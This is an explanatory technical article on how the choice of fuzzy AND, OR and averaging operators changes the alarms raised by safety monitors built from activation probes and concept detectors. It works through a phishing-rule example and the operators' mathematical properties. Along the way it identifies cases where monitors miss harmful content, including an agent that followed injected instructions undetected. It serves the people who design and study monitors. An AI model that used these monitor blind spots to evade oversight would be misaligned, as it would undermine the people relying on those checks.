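# How the choice of AND, OR and averaging operators affects safety monitors built from concept detectors

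## How a monitor turns concept scores into an alarm

A safety monitor runs alongside a language model and raises an alarm when a conversation shows signs of harm. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute lists two responses that the alarm can trigger, an automatic safeguard or a human review. Some monitors are language models that read the whole conversation. Others consist of many small detectors, which each score one simple concept, such as "makes a threat" or "asks for payment details", and a rule that joins the concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

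Ordinary logic defines AND and OR for statements that are either true or false, but a detector gives a number between 0 and 1. Whoever builds the monitor therefore has to choose formulas for AND and OR that work on numbers, and the many available formulas give different results. The same three scores can combine to 0.60 under one choice and 0.80 under another, so with an alarm set at 0.7, only the second monitor stops the conversation. No published experiment seems to have changed only the formula in a rule-based monitor of a language model. The evidence on the choice comes from proofs, from measurements on monitors that each use one formula, and from other fields that combine scores.

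### Activations, probes and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on activations to recognise one concept. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

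Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the monitored model already computes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations with serious consequences, using roughly a millionth of the computation. AI companies now run probes on live traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work behind Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The internal monitoring system that OpenAI describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also uses activation probes as its first layer.

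Google's probes detect a whole category of harm, but a probe for a single concept works the same way. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They then fed stories to a language model and recorded each probe's score after every word. In one story, the ambition score rose above 0.5 as the newest words implied ambition and fell below 0.5 when the text moved on.

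A concept detector can be a prompted language model instead of a probe. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model whether a statement such as "the user request is harmful" is true. They then divide the probability that its next token is "True" by the total probability of "True" and "False". The result is also between 0 and 1, and a rule can use it like any other score.

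### Thresholds, error rates and calibration

To decide whether to raise an alarm, a monitor compares a score with a threshold. Two rates measure how well the threshold works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that do. Lowering the threshold can increase both rates and never reduces either. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

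A monitor can have a large area under the ROC curve and still be a poor alarm, because the area averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds in advance to keep false alarms below a fixed budget and then measured how much harm the monitors caught. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a monitor that used both activations and text had an area of 0.957 and detected 64% of the high-stakes cases with a budget of 5% false alarms. A probe on an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions had an area of 0.922 but, at the same budget, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. This second test was small, with two fewer cases than the minimum Gao had set beforehand, but zero out of 38 is hard to attribute to sample size. McKenzie and colleagues found a milder version of this gap between area and detection.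 At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%.

A detector's ROC curve depends only on the order of its scores, so squaring every score leaves the curve unchanged, even though a 0.6 becomes 0.36. Calibration depends on the values of the scores. If a detector is calibrated, 70% of the cases it scores 0.7 contain the concept. These values matter when a rule multiplies or adds scores.

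Probes often rank inputs well but give poorly calibrated scores. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found an average gap of 0.34 between score and observed frequency for probes that judge medical statements, compared with the usual limit of 0.05 for good calibration. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve from scores to frequencies, cut the gap to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style still exceeded the limit. One cause is that engineers often give extra weight to the rarer class during training, which shifts the whole scale of the outputs. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats its probes' outputs as a ranking and reports no calibration figure.

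*Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) fits two separate functions to human labels. A threshold turns a score into a yes or no, and a curve turns the score into the probability that a human would see the concept. A good threshold does not calibrate the scores, so even when every detector has one, the scores that the monitor's rule combines can be poor estimates of that probability.

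### One conversation, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks a model to write a text message from a parcel company. The model writes that a delivery has failed and tells the reader to follow a link and confirm some details. Three concept detectors run while it writes: "writes content", "tells the reader to click" and "asks for personal information". Each detector scores every token, so a 200-token message produces 600 scores.

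The next stage reduces each detector's 200 scores to one. McKenzie and colleagues tried several ways to summarise a text, including the mean, the maximum, the score at the last token and the highest average within a sliding window. This example uses the maximum. The "click" detector stays near 0 for most of the message but peaks at 0.6 on the words about the link, so its score is 0.6. "Writes content" reaches 0.9. "Asks for personal information" reaches only 0.3 because the phrase about confirming details is vague.

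The monitor then applies the rule using an operator, the numerical function that stands for AND or OR, which combines the three numbers into one. If this final score is above the threshold, the monitor raises the alarm. Depending on the system, the alarm may cut off the reply or trigger a slower, better check. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic to the company's model Claude and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Far more false positives are acceptable when an alarm only prompts a closer look than when it interrupts a user.

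### Joining concepts and pooling detectors

Engineers use "combining" for two different operations. Joining puts detectors of different concepts into a rule, as in the parcel example. Pooling merges several detectors of the same behaviour into one better estimate. McKenzie and colleagues pool by sending the cases a probe is least certain about to a language model and averaging the two scores. Both scores estimate whether the conversation is high-stakes, and averaging them makes sense only if their scales are comparable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's system, also pools linear probes with classifiers outside the model.

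Averaging can suit pooling, which combines detectors for the same concept, but fail at joining, which combines detectors for different concepts, because a low score means different things in the two cases. Suppose two detectors give 0.9 and 0.1. If both detect phishing (messages that trick people into handing over information or clicking a malicious link), the scores conflict, and an average of 0.5 is a fair summary. If one detects "writes content" and the other "tells the reader to click", the scores are consistent, because the model is writing something that contains no instruction to click. A rule that requires both concepts should then give a low score, but averaging would give harmless emails like this one 0.5.

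### The running example

The rule for the parcel message is:

*writes content* AND (*tells the reader to click* OR *asks for personal information*)

This rule shortens the phishing rule that Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) wrote for their rule-based monitor in *GAVEL*. The concept scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows the calculation for four pairs of operators, starting inside the bracket.

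| Operators | OR of 0.6 and 0.3 | AND of 0.9 with that result | Alarm at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for AND, maximum for OR | max(0.6, 0.3) = 0.60 | min(0.9, 0.60) = 0.60 | No |
| Product | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 | No |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.90 | max(0, 0.9 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.80 | Yes |
| Geometric mean for AND, maximum for OR | max(0.6, 0.3) = 0.60 | √(0.9 × 0.60) ≈ 0.735 | Yes |

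All four rows use the same detectors, rule and threshold, so their results differ only because each formula treats partial evidence differently. With the maximum, the weak score for a request for personal information has no effect, because the score for a click instruction is higher. The product form of OR gives the weaker score some weight, and the Łukasiewicz form adds the two scores. The geometric mean is a kind of average, so its result of 0.735 is between 0.9 and 0.6, whereas the minimum equals the lower score and the product is below it.

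Łukasiewicz operators are not always the most likely to raise an alarm. If the vague phrase about details is removed, the personal-information score drops from 0.3 to 0. Minimum and maximum still give 0.60, and the geometric mean still gives 0.735. The product falls to 0.54, and Łukasiewicz falls from the highest of the four results to the lowest, at 0.50. The Łukasiewicz OR adds scores, so scattered weak evidence can produce a high result, but the AND starts at 1 and subtracts the full amount by which each score falls short of 1.

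Some of these differences arise only because the threshold stays at 0.7. A builder who changed the operators would normally set the threshold again on test data. For a plain AND of two concepts, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so a threshold of 0.7 on the mean raises the same alarms as a threshold of 0.49 on the product. After such an adjustment, the choice of operator matters only where it changes which of two conversations scores higher. For example, the parcel message scores the same with or without the vague phrase under the maximum, but it scores higher with the phrase under the product and Łukasiewicz operators.

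### Thresholds before the rule or after it

Early thresholding avoids the choice of formula. The monitor first compares each detector's score with that detector's own threshold, which turns the score into a 0 or a 1, and then applies ordinary Boolean logic to the results. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) applies this method to features that a second network extracts from a model's activations. A feature counts as present when it exceeds its own threshold, for instance the 95th percentile of its usual values, and the monitor blocks a prompt when the present features satisfy the rule. In soft combination, the monitor applies the rule to the scores themselves and a threshold only to the result. PL-Guard works this way, with a final threshold of 0.5.

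Early thresholding doesn't require detectors to share a common scale, which suits badly calibrated probes, and a plain list of concepts is enough to explain an alarm. However, it discards how far each score lay from its threshold. In the parcel example, thresholds of 0.5 turn the scores into 1, 1 and 0, and the alarm goes off. If the threshold of the "click" detector is raised to 0.65, the alarm does not go off.

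Two other conversations show the loss more clearly. Conversation A scores 0.51, 0.51 and 0 on the three concepts; conversation B scores 0.99, 0.49 and 0.49. With every threshold at 0.5, A raises an alarm and B does not. The product operators reverse the order, giving A 0.26 and B 0.73. Whether B deserves more suspicion depends on whether its two scores of 0.49 are separate pieces of evidence or two reactions to the same phrase, but early thresholding discards the scores before the monitor can take this into account.

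Minimum and maximum behave more like early thresholding than the other operators do. The minimum of several scores exceeds 0.5 exactly when all of them do, and the maximum exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one does. So for any rule without NOT, soft combination with minimum and maximum raises the same alarms as Boolean logic with one threshold shared by all the detectors. This combination gives A a score of 0.51 and B a score of 0.49. The builder gains a final score and a single threshold to adjust, but can no longer set a separate threshold for each detector.

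Designers of fingerprint and face recognition systems faced the same choice earlier, though they were mostly combining evidence about one person's identity. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) distinguishes score-level fusion, which takes the mean, maximum or minimum of several match scores, from decision-level fusion, which typically takes a majority vote. According to *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018), scores carry rich information about a match, while decisions leave the least flexibility but may be all that a commercial product reveals. A safety monitor has the same limit if one of its detectors is an outside moderation service that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged".

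## The fuzzy operators and the axioms they satisfy

Most of the formulas that a monitor can use for AND and OR come from fuzzy logic, the study of statements that are true to a degree. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) started the field by giving every object a grade of membership, between 0 and 1, in classes that have no sharp border, such as the numbers "much greater than 1". Zadeh used the smaller of two grades for AND, the larger for OR, and 1 minus the grade for NOT. The paper compares grades to the mesh sizes of sieves. AND is like two sieves placed one behind the other, where only what fits through the finer mesh gets through, and OR is like two sieves side by side, where anything that fits through the coarser mesh does. The paper also defines the product of two grades as an alternative.

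Fuzzy logicians now usually start from a list of conditions that any reasonable AND should meet. A function that meets them is called a triangular norm, or t-norm, a name older than fuzzy logic. According to *Triangular norms. Position paper I* (Klement, Mesiar and Pap, 2004), mathematicians first needed such functions to state the triangle inequality for spaces in which the distance between two points is a probability distribution instead of a number.

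### The four axioms

Let T(a, b) stand for the AND of two scores a and b. T is a t-norm if it satisfies four axioms for all scores from 0 to 1:

- Commutativity: T(a, b) = T(b, a). The order of the detectors does not matter, so "makes a threat AND asks for payment details" scores the same as the reverse.
- Associativity: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c). Grouping does not matter either. A rule with five concepts needs no brackets, and a program can combine the scores two at a time.
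- Monotonicity: if b ≤ c, then T(a, b) ≤ T(a, c). Stronger evidence for one concept never lowers the score of the AND.
- Neutral element: T(a, 1) = a. A concept that is certainly present drops out, and the remaining concepts determine the score.

The axioms imply that a score of 0 from any one detector makes the whole AND 0. By commutativity and monotonicity, T(a, 0) = T(0, a) ≤ T(0, 1), and T(0, 1) is 0 because 1 is neutral. The axioms also imply that all t-norms agree when either score is 0 or 1, and that they match ordinary logic when both are. The choice of t-norm therefore matters only when both scores are strictly between 0 and 1, as most detector scores are.

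Some plausible formulas fail these axioms. The arithmetic mean, for example, is not associative. The mean of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.60, but a program that averages 0.9 and 0.6 first, then averages the result with 0.3, gets 0.525. If it starts with 0.6 and 0.3, it gets 0.675. With a threshold of 0.6, the order of averaging would determine whether the alarm goes off. *NeSyCat* (Schellhorn and Mossakowski, 2026), a framework for systems that join neural networks to logic, requires AND and OR to be associative so that the order of evaluation makes no difference.

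### The standard operators and their order

Each AND operator has a matching OR, defined using NOT. In ordinary logic, "A or B" means the same as "not (not-A and not-B)". The standard negation turns a score a into 1 − a, which gives the t-conorm S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). A t-conorm satisfies the same axioms as a t-norm, except that its neutral element is 0, so a concept that is certainly absent doesn't change the result of an OR.

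| Operators | AND of a and b | OR of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |
| Drastic | min(a, b) if either score is 1, otherwise 0 | max(a, b) if either score is 0, otherwise 1 |

The drastic operators are useless in a monitor, since two scores of 0.99 give an AND of 0 and two scores of 0.01 give an OR of 1. They are of theoretical interest because every t-norm lies between the drastic product and the minimum. The minimum is the upper limit because monotonicity and the neutral element give T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a, and likewise T(a, b) ≤ b. For the lower limit, if one score is 1, every t-norm, including the drastic product, returns the other score. If neither score is 1, the drastic product is 0, the lowest possible value.

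Within these limits, the Łukasiewicz AND never exceeds the product, because ab − (a + b − 1) = (1 − a)(1 − b), which is never negative. From strictest to most lenient, the ANDs are drastic, Łukasiewicz, product and minimum. Negation reverses the order for OR, so the maximum gives the lowest result and the drastic operator the highest. Replacing minimum and maximum with the Łukasiewicz pair therefore makes every AND stricter and every OR more lenient. In a rule that contains both, the score can rise or fall, as the parcel message showed when the vague phrase about details disappeared.

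An operator T is idempotent if combining any score with itself returns that score, so that T(a, a) = a. The minimum is the only idempotent t-norm. Suppose T is idempotent and a ≤ b. Then a = T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ min(a, b) = a, so T(a, b) = min(a, b). With other t-norms, accidentally repeating a concept in a rule can change the result. For instance, 0.9 AND 0.9 is 0.81 with the product and 0.80 with Łukasiewicz.

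The product and Łukasiewicz AND operators convert each score a into a penalty, add the penalties and convert the total back into a score. The Łukasiewicz penalty is the shortfall 1 − a, and the AND reaches 0 once the shortfalls add up to 1. The product's penalty is −ln a, which grows without limit as a approaches 0, so the AND can become tiny but reaches 0 only if one of the scores is 0. Klement, Mesiar and Pap (2004), in *Triangular norms. Position paper II*, call such a penalty function an additive generator, and the minimum operator does not have one.

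Builders who want something between the standard operators can use a family of t-norms with an adjustable parameter. The Frank family has a positive parameter λ, and for every value except 1 its formula is

T(a, b) = log_λ(1 + (λ^a − 1)(λ^b − 1) / (λ − 1)).

The formula approaches the minimum as λ goes to 0, the product as λ goes to 1 and Łukasiewicz as λ goes to infinity. For scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the minimum gives 0.60, the product 0.54 and Łukasiewicz 0.50. A λ of 0.01 gives 0.582, and a λ of 10 gives 0.518. Throughout the family, the AND and the OR of two scores a and b add up to a + b, as they do for the probabilities of two events.

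The Yager family defines AND as 1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), or 0 if that is negative. A p of 1 gives the Łukasiewicz AND, and large values of p approach the minimum. With p = 2, the formula combines the shortfalls, 1 − a and 1 − b, as the Pythagorean theorem combines the two shorter sides of a right triangle, so scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.588. These families add no fundamentally new behaviour, because Klement and colleagues report that rescaling the three standard t-norms and piecing them together yields every continuous t-norm.

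Minimum and maximum are useful when the scale of the scores is unreliable, because applying the same increasing correction curve to every detector does not change how a rule without NOT ranks conversations. The rule returns the corrected version of its old result. With the other operators, the correction can reverse the ranking. Suppose a rule takes the OR of two concepts, and one conversation scores 0.6 and 0 while a second scores 0.4 and 0.4. The product form of OR ranks the second conversation higher, at 0.64 against 0.60. If the correction squares every score, the second conversation ranks lower, at 0.29 against 0.36. The Łukasiewicz OR also reverses the order. Minimum and maximum lose this advantage if each detector needs its own curve, as separately trained probes may.

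### How rule length changes the score

| Operators | AND of five scores of 0.9 | OR of twenty scores of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Five scores of 0.9 are strong evidence for each part of a five-part rule, and the minimum stays at 0.9 however many parts the rule has. The product and Łukasiewicz results fall with every added concept because each score below 1 lowers them. If an alarm requires a result above 0.7 and every detector scores 0.9, a product AND can raise it with at most three concepts and a Łukasiewicz AND with at most two. With five equal scores, each must exceed 0.931 under the product and 0.94 under Łukasiewicz. An AND of ten scores of 0.9 is 0.35 under the product but 0 under Łukasiewicz, the same result as if every concept were absent.

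Long ORs have the opposite problem, since many low scores can combine into a high one. A monitor for twenty kinds of harm may produce twenty scores of 0.05, each close to a clear no, in a harmless conversation. The maximum is still 0.05, but the product OR gives 0.64. Fifteen such scores are enough to pass a threshold of 0.7 under the Łukasiewicz OR, and 24 are enough under the product OR. Whether 0.05 or 0.64 is closer to the truth depends on how likely the concepts are to occur together, which the axioms do not determine.

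The product causes problems when rules of different lengths share one threshold. Two concepts at 0.85 give 0.72 and pass a threshold of 0.7, while five concepts at 0.9 give 0.59 and fail, even though every detector in the longer rule is more confident. The builder can set a separate threshold for each rule, or switch to the geometric mean and keep 0.7 for all of them. The two options give the same alarms if the product's threshold for n concepts is 0.7 to the power n, which is 0.17 for five.

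### Equivalent rules with unequal scores

In ordinary logic, the phishing rule from the parcel example has an equivalent longer form:

(*writes content* AND *tells the reader to click*) OR (*writes content* AND *asks for personal information*)

The scores are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Minimum and maximum give 0.60 for both forms of the rule. The product result rises from 0.648 to 0.664, and the Łukasiewicz result falls from 0.80 to 0.70, which is no longer above the threshold of 0.7. A Łukasiewicz monitor would therefore raise an alarm with the first form but not the second.

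The longer form uses the score for "writes content" twice. If that score is a and the other two are b and c, then with product operators the longer form scores higher by abc(1 − a), which is between 0 and 0.25. With Łukasiewicz operators, the longer form can score higher or lower, and the difference can be much larger. If a is 0.5 and the other scores are 1, the shorter form gives 0.5 and the longer form gives 1. If all three scores are 0.5, the shorter form still gives 0.5, but the longer form gives 0.

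Distributivity, the law that allows a common part to move in and out of brackets, fails here. Klement and colleagues state that when AND is a t-norm and OR is a t-conorm, A AND (B OR C) equals (A AND B) OR (A AND C) for all scores if and only if OR is the maximum. The same law with AND and OR exchanged holds if and only if AND is the minimum. They also cite an early paper on the special position of minimum and maximum, Bellman and Giertz's *On the analytic formalism of the theory of fuzzy sets* (1973).

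Distributivity forces AND to be the minimum. Kreinovich, Batyrshin and colleagues attribute this result to Alsina, Trillas and Valverde (1983) in *In Alsina et al. Derivation of Min-Max Fuzzy Logic from Distributivity*. In the proof, distributivity gives a OR (0 AND 0) = (a OR 0) AND (a OR 0). Since 0 AND 0 is 0, and a OR 0 is a, this reduces to a = a AND a, so AND is idempotent. An idempotent, monotone AND that never exceeds either score must be the minimum.

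A builder can keep half of distributivity by pairing the maximum for OR with an AND other than the minimum. The phishing rule then scores the same in both forms, whether the AND is the product or the geometric mean. But this pairing breaks De Morgan's laws, the rules for moving NOT in and out of brackets. With the product for AND, for example, NOT (A OR B) does not always score the same as (NOT A) AND (NOT B).

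Minimum and maximum break two other laws. In ordinary logic, "A or not A" is always true (the law of excluded middle) and "A and not A" is always false (the law of non-contradiction). If concept A scores 0.4, "not A" scores 0.6, so the maximum gives "A or not A" a score of 0.6 and the minimum gives "A and not A" a score of 0.4. The product operators come closer, with 0.76 and 0.24, and the Łukasiewicz operators give exactly 1 and 0.

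These failures can make a monitor miss an obvious threat. Suppose one team writes the rule "makes a threat AND addresses a child", and another writes "makes a threat AND NOT addresses a child". An OR of the two rules covers every threat, so it should score the same as the threat detector alone. If that detector gives 0.9 and the child detector gives 0.4, the OR scores 0.60 with minimum and maximum, 0.71 with the product and 0.80 with Łukasiewicz. Simplifying the OR to "makes a threat" requires distributivity, to factor out the threat, and then the excluded middle, to remove "a child or not a child". Minimum and maximum violate the excluded middle, Łukasiewicz violates distributivity, and the product violates both. At a threshold of 0.7, a monitor with minimum and maximum would miss a threat that the threat detector scored 0.9, only because of an uncertain score for an irrelevant concept.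 A threshold of 0.5 would avoid this, since minimum and maximum then match Boolean logic even for rules with NOT, except when a score is exactly 0.5.

| Law of ordinary logic | Minimum and maximum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and grouping do not matter; De Morgan's laws | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A AND A = A, and A OR A = A | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C) | Holds | Fails | Fails |
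| A OR (A AND B) = A | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| A OR NOT A is true, and A AND NOT A is false | Fails | Fails | Holds |

No combination of t-norm, t-conorm and negation satisfies every law in the table. Minimum and maximum are the only pair that satisfies full distributivity, and no negation makes that pair satisfy both excluded middle and non-contradiction for every score.

Shared rule sets are especially prone to this problem, because several people add to them without checking for overlap. Suppose a set already contains the rule "tells the reader to click", which scores 0.6 on the parcel message, and someone adds the special case "writes content AND tells the reader to click". In ordinary logic the addition changes nothing, and the maximum stays at 0.60. The product OR of the two rules is 0.82, and the Łukasiewicz OR is 1, so a redundant rule sets off the alarm. Anyone who publishes rules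 therefore needs to publish the operators, the brackets and the threshold with them. Software that simplifies rules automatically carries the same risk. It can safely reorder and regroup terms and apply De Morgan's laws with any of the three standard pairs, but it can safely remove duplicates or factor out a common concept only with minimum and maximum.

### Means and ordered weighted averages

Giannini, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms*, classify functions by how their outputs compare with the minimum and maximum of their inputs. A conjunctive function never exceeds the minimum, a disjunctive function never falls below the maximum, and an averaging function stays between the two. All t-norms are conjunctive, so a mean can be a t-norm only if it is the minimum.

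The power mean covers the most familiar averages. For n scores and a parameter p, it is

((a₁^p + a₂^p + … + aₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n scores. The result is close to the minimum score when p is very negative and close to the maximum when p is very large. For scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the result is 0.64 at p = −10, 0.735 for the geometric mean and 0.75 for the arithmetic mean.

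An ordered weighted average sorts the scores from highest to lowest and gives each position a fixed weight, with weights that add up to 1. For three concepts, the weights 1, 0, 0 give the maximum, 0, 0, 1 give the minimum, and equal weights give the arithmetic mean. The weights 0, 1, 0 give the middle score, which a monitor could use for the condition "at least two of these three concepts". The weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 make the operator more like AND by emphasising the lower scores, and they combine scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.51.

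Zadeh noticed that any value between the minimum and maximum of two scores is a weighted average of them. Means therefore differ only in how they set the weights. The arithmetic mean fixes the weights in advance, an ordered weighted average assigns them by rank, and the geometric mean gives more weight to the lower score.

Power means and ordered weighted averages are commutative, monotone and idempotent. Apart from extreme cases such as the minimum, they are not associative in general, and 1 is not a neutral element. The missing neutral element matters most for a monitor. Suppose a rule joins five concepts with AND, four detectors score 1 and the fifth scores 0.2. Every t-norm gives 0.2, because combining a score with 1 leaves it unchanged. The arithmetic mean gives 0.84 and the geometric mean 0.72, so both pass a threshold of 0.7 although one required concept is probably absent. The more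 concepts the rule has, the more easily high scores outweigh a low one. The product has the opposite problem, since a rule with many concepts can score low even when every detector scores fairly high.

Giannini and colleagues consider means unsuitable for AND and OR because they do not reproduce ordinary logic. This is true of the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.5 for scores of 1 and 0, where ordinary AND gives 0 and OR gives 1. Using the mean for AND also makes OR the same formula, because negating the scores, averaging them and negating the result returns the original average. A monitor that used the mean for both would give "a threat and a payment request" the same score as "a threat or a payment request".

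The objection does not apply to the geometric mean as a formula for AND, because its result is 0 whenever any score is 0 and 1 when all scores are 1. Schellhorn and Mossakowski leave open whether any useful operators match ordinary logic at 0 and 1 without being associative and having neutral elements. The geometric mean is at least a simple candidate. Klement and colleagues also allow for such formulas. They describe the t-norm axioms as generally accepted, with the notable exception of "compensatory operators", which may be non-associative.

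### Duplicates, grouping and sensitivity

No AND operator can combine the three properties a builder might want from the different approaches: repeating a concept changes nothing, the grouping of concepts does not matter, and a rise in any score raises the result.

In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) study robots that learn tasks written in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how measurements should change over time. Scores are positive when the robot meets a condition and negative when it does not, and the usual AND is the minimum. They object that the minimum hides progress, because improving one part of a task has no effect unless that part was the single worst. They therefore want an AND whose result rises when any one of several equal scores rises, and they observe in a brief remark, with an example, that such an AND cannot be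 associative.

Their example carries over to scores between 0 and 1. The lists 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 differ only in the middle score, which is higher in the second, so an AND that responds to every score would have to give the second list a higher result. But if grouping does not matter and duplicates have no effect, the repeated scores in each list merge and both lists reduce to 0.6 AND 0.9, so their results must be equal.

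This adds nothing new for t-norms, because the only idempotent t-norm is the minimum, which depends only on the lowest score. But the argument does not use the neutral element, so it also applies to means.

| AND operator | Duplicates have no effect | Grouping does not matter | Every score affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes, unless another score is 0 |
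| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | Only while the result is above 0 |
| Geometric mean | Yes | No | Yes, unless another score is 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | No | Yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity and defined a separate AND for each number of inputs. A monitor can do the same if its software treats "A AND B AND C" as one operation on three scores rather than two operations on pairs. Nested rules still need care, because a rule that takes another rule's result as an input gives all the concepts in that other rule the combined weight of a single concept.

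They also wanted the result to have the correct sign, stay between the lowest and highest scores, change smoothly, and scale in proportion when all the scores do. They show that an AND with all of these properties cannot be monotone. If one score stays at −1 and the other rises from −1 without limit, the result first rises and then falls back towards −1. In a safety monitor, stronger evidence of harm could therefore lower the alarm score. The arithmetic and geometric means are monotone on scores from 0 to 1, so sensitivity to every score does not by itself cause this problem. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proves monotonicity on signed scores for an averaging AND that is also commutative and idempotent.

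## What a combined score means as a probability

A score of 0.7 for "makes a threat" can be a degree of membership, meaning how threatening the message is, or a probability, meaning how likely it is to be a threat. "You'll regret this" is somewhat threatening, and learning more about the sender may not change that. "See you at six" is either an ordinary appointment or a serious threat, and a reader without the background can only guess which. Both messages could score 0.5. Zadeh designed the fuzzy operators for degrees of membership, but a builder who measures calibration treats the scores as probabilities.

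### Degrees of membership and probabilities

Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, explain a degree of membership as uncertainty about what a word means. Their example is "Mary is young". Suppose 30% of people stop calling someone young at 25 and the other 70% at 35. If Mary is 30, the statement is true to degree 0.7, even though everyone knows her age. For a threat detector, the degree is the share of people who would call the message a threat if they knew its full context. A probe trained on many people's labels may come close to that share, but its score also depends on how much information the activations contain, so most detector scores probably mix degree and probability.

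A formula can combine degrees of truth but not, in general, probabilities. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, hold that a logic may compute the partial truth of a compound statement from the partial truth of its components. They show that no calculus can compute uncertainty this way for AND, OR and NOT together when the statements are simply true or false. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, give the example of sunshine at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight. The probability of both depends on how the weather at noon relates to the weather at midnight, which can't be determined from the two separate probabilities.

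The probability of "A and B" can't be calculated from the probabilities of A and B alone. In a coin toss, "heads" and "not heads" each have a probability of 0.5. The probability of "heads and heads" is 0.5, while the probability of "heads and not heads" is 0. A formula for AND would have the same inputs, 0.5 and 0.5, in both cases but would have to return different answers. According to *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, any measure of belief that doesn't account for this problem is limited, at worst, to the values 0 and 1.

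Even the minimum is generally only an upper bound on the probability of "A and B". Dubois and Prade point out that the same is true in possibility theory, an alternative to probability that measures how far the evidence leaves a statement open. They were replying to a critic who had attributed to the theory the rule that the possibility of "A and B" equals the minimum of the two possibilities.

### The Fréchet bounds

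The separate probabilities do at least limit the probability of an AND. Let a be the probability of concept A and b the probability of concept B. Every conversation that contains both concepts contains A and contains B, so P(A and B) cannot exceed a or b. For the lower limit, start with

P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B),

which holds because a + b counts the overlap twice. Since P(A or B) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1, and it cannot be negative. Therefore

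max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

Substituting these limits into the equation for OR gives

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

George Boole's work in the 1850s already implied these inequalities. Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935, and they now carry his name.

The limits are the standard fuzzy operators. Minimum and maximum give the correct probabilities when the concepts overlap as much as possible, so that the rarer concept occurs only when the more common one does. The Łukasiewicz operators are correct when the concepts overlap as little as possible, and the product operators are correct when the concepts are independent, so that the presence of one does not change the probability of the other.

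| Overlap between the concepts | Correct operators | 0.9 AND 0.6 | 0.9 OR 0.6 | 0.3 AND 0.3 | 0.3 OR 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Independent | Product | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| As large as possible | Minimum and maximum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 90 contain a threat and 60 contain a payment request. Only 10 conversations lack a threat, so at least 50 must contain both. If 30 conversations contained a threat and 30 contained a payment request, the number containing both could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

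The width of the range is the distance from the more certain score to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. For scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the more certain score is 0.9, so the range is 0.1 wide. If one detector gives 0.99, all three operators agree to within 0.01, whatever the other detector gives. The range is widest when both scores are 0.5, where it runs from 0 to 0.5.

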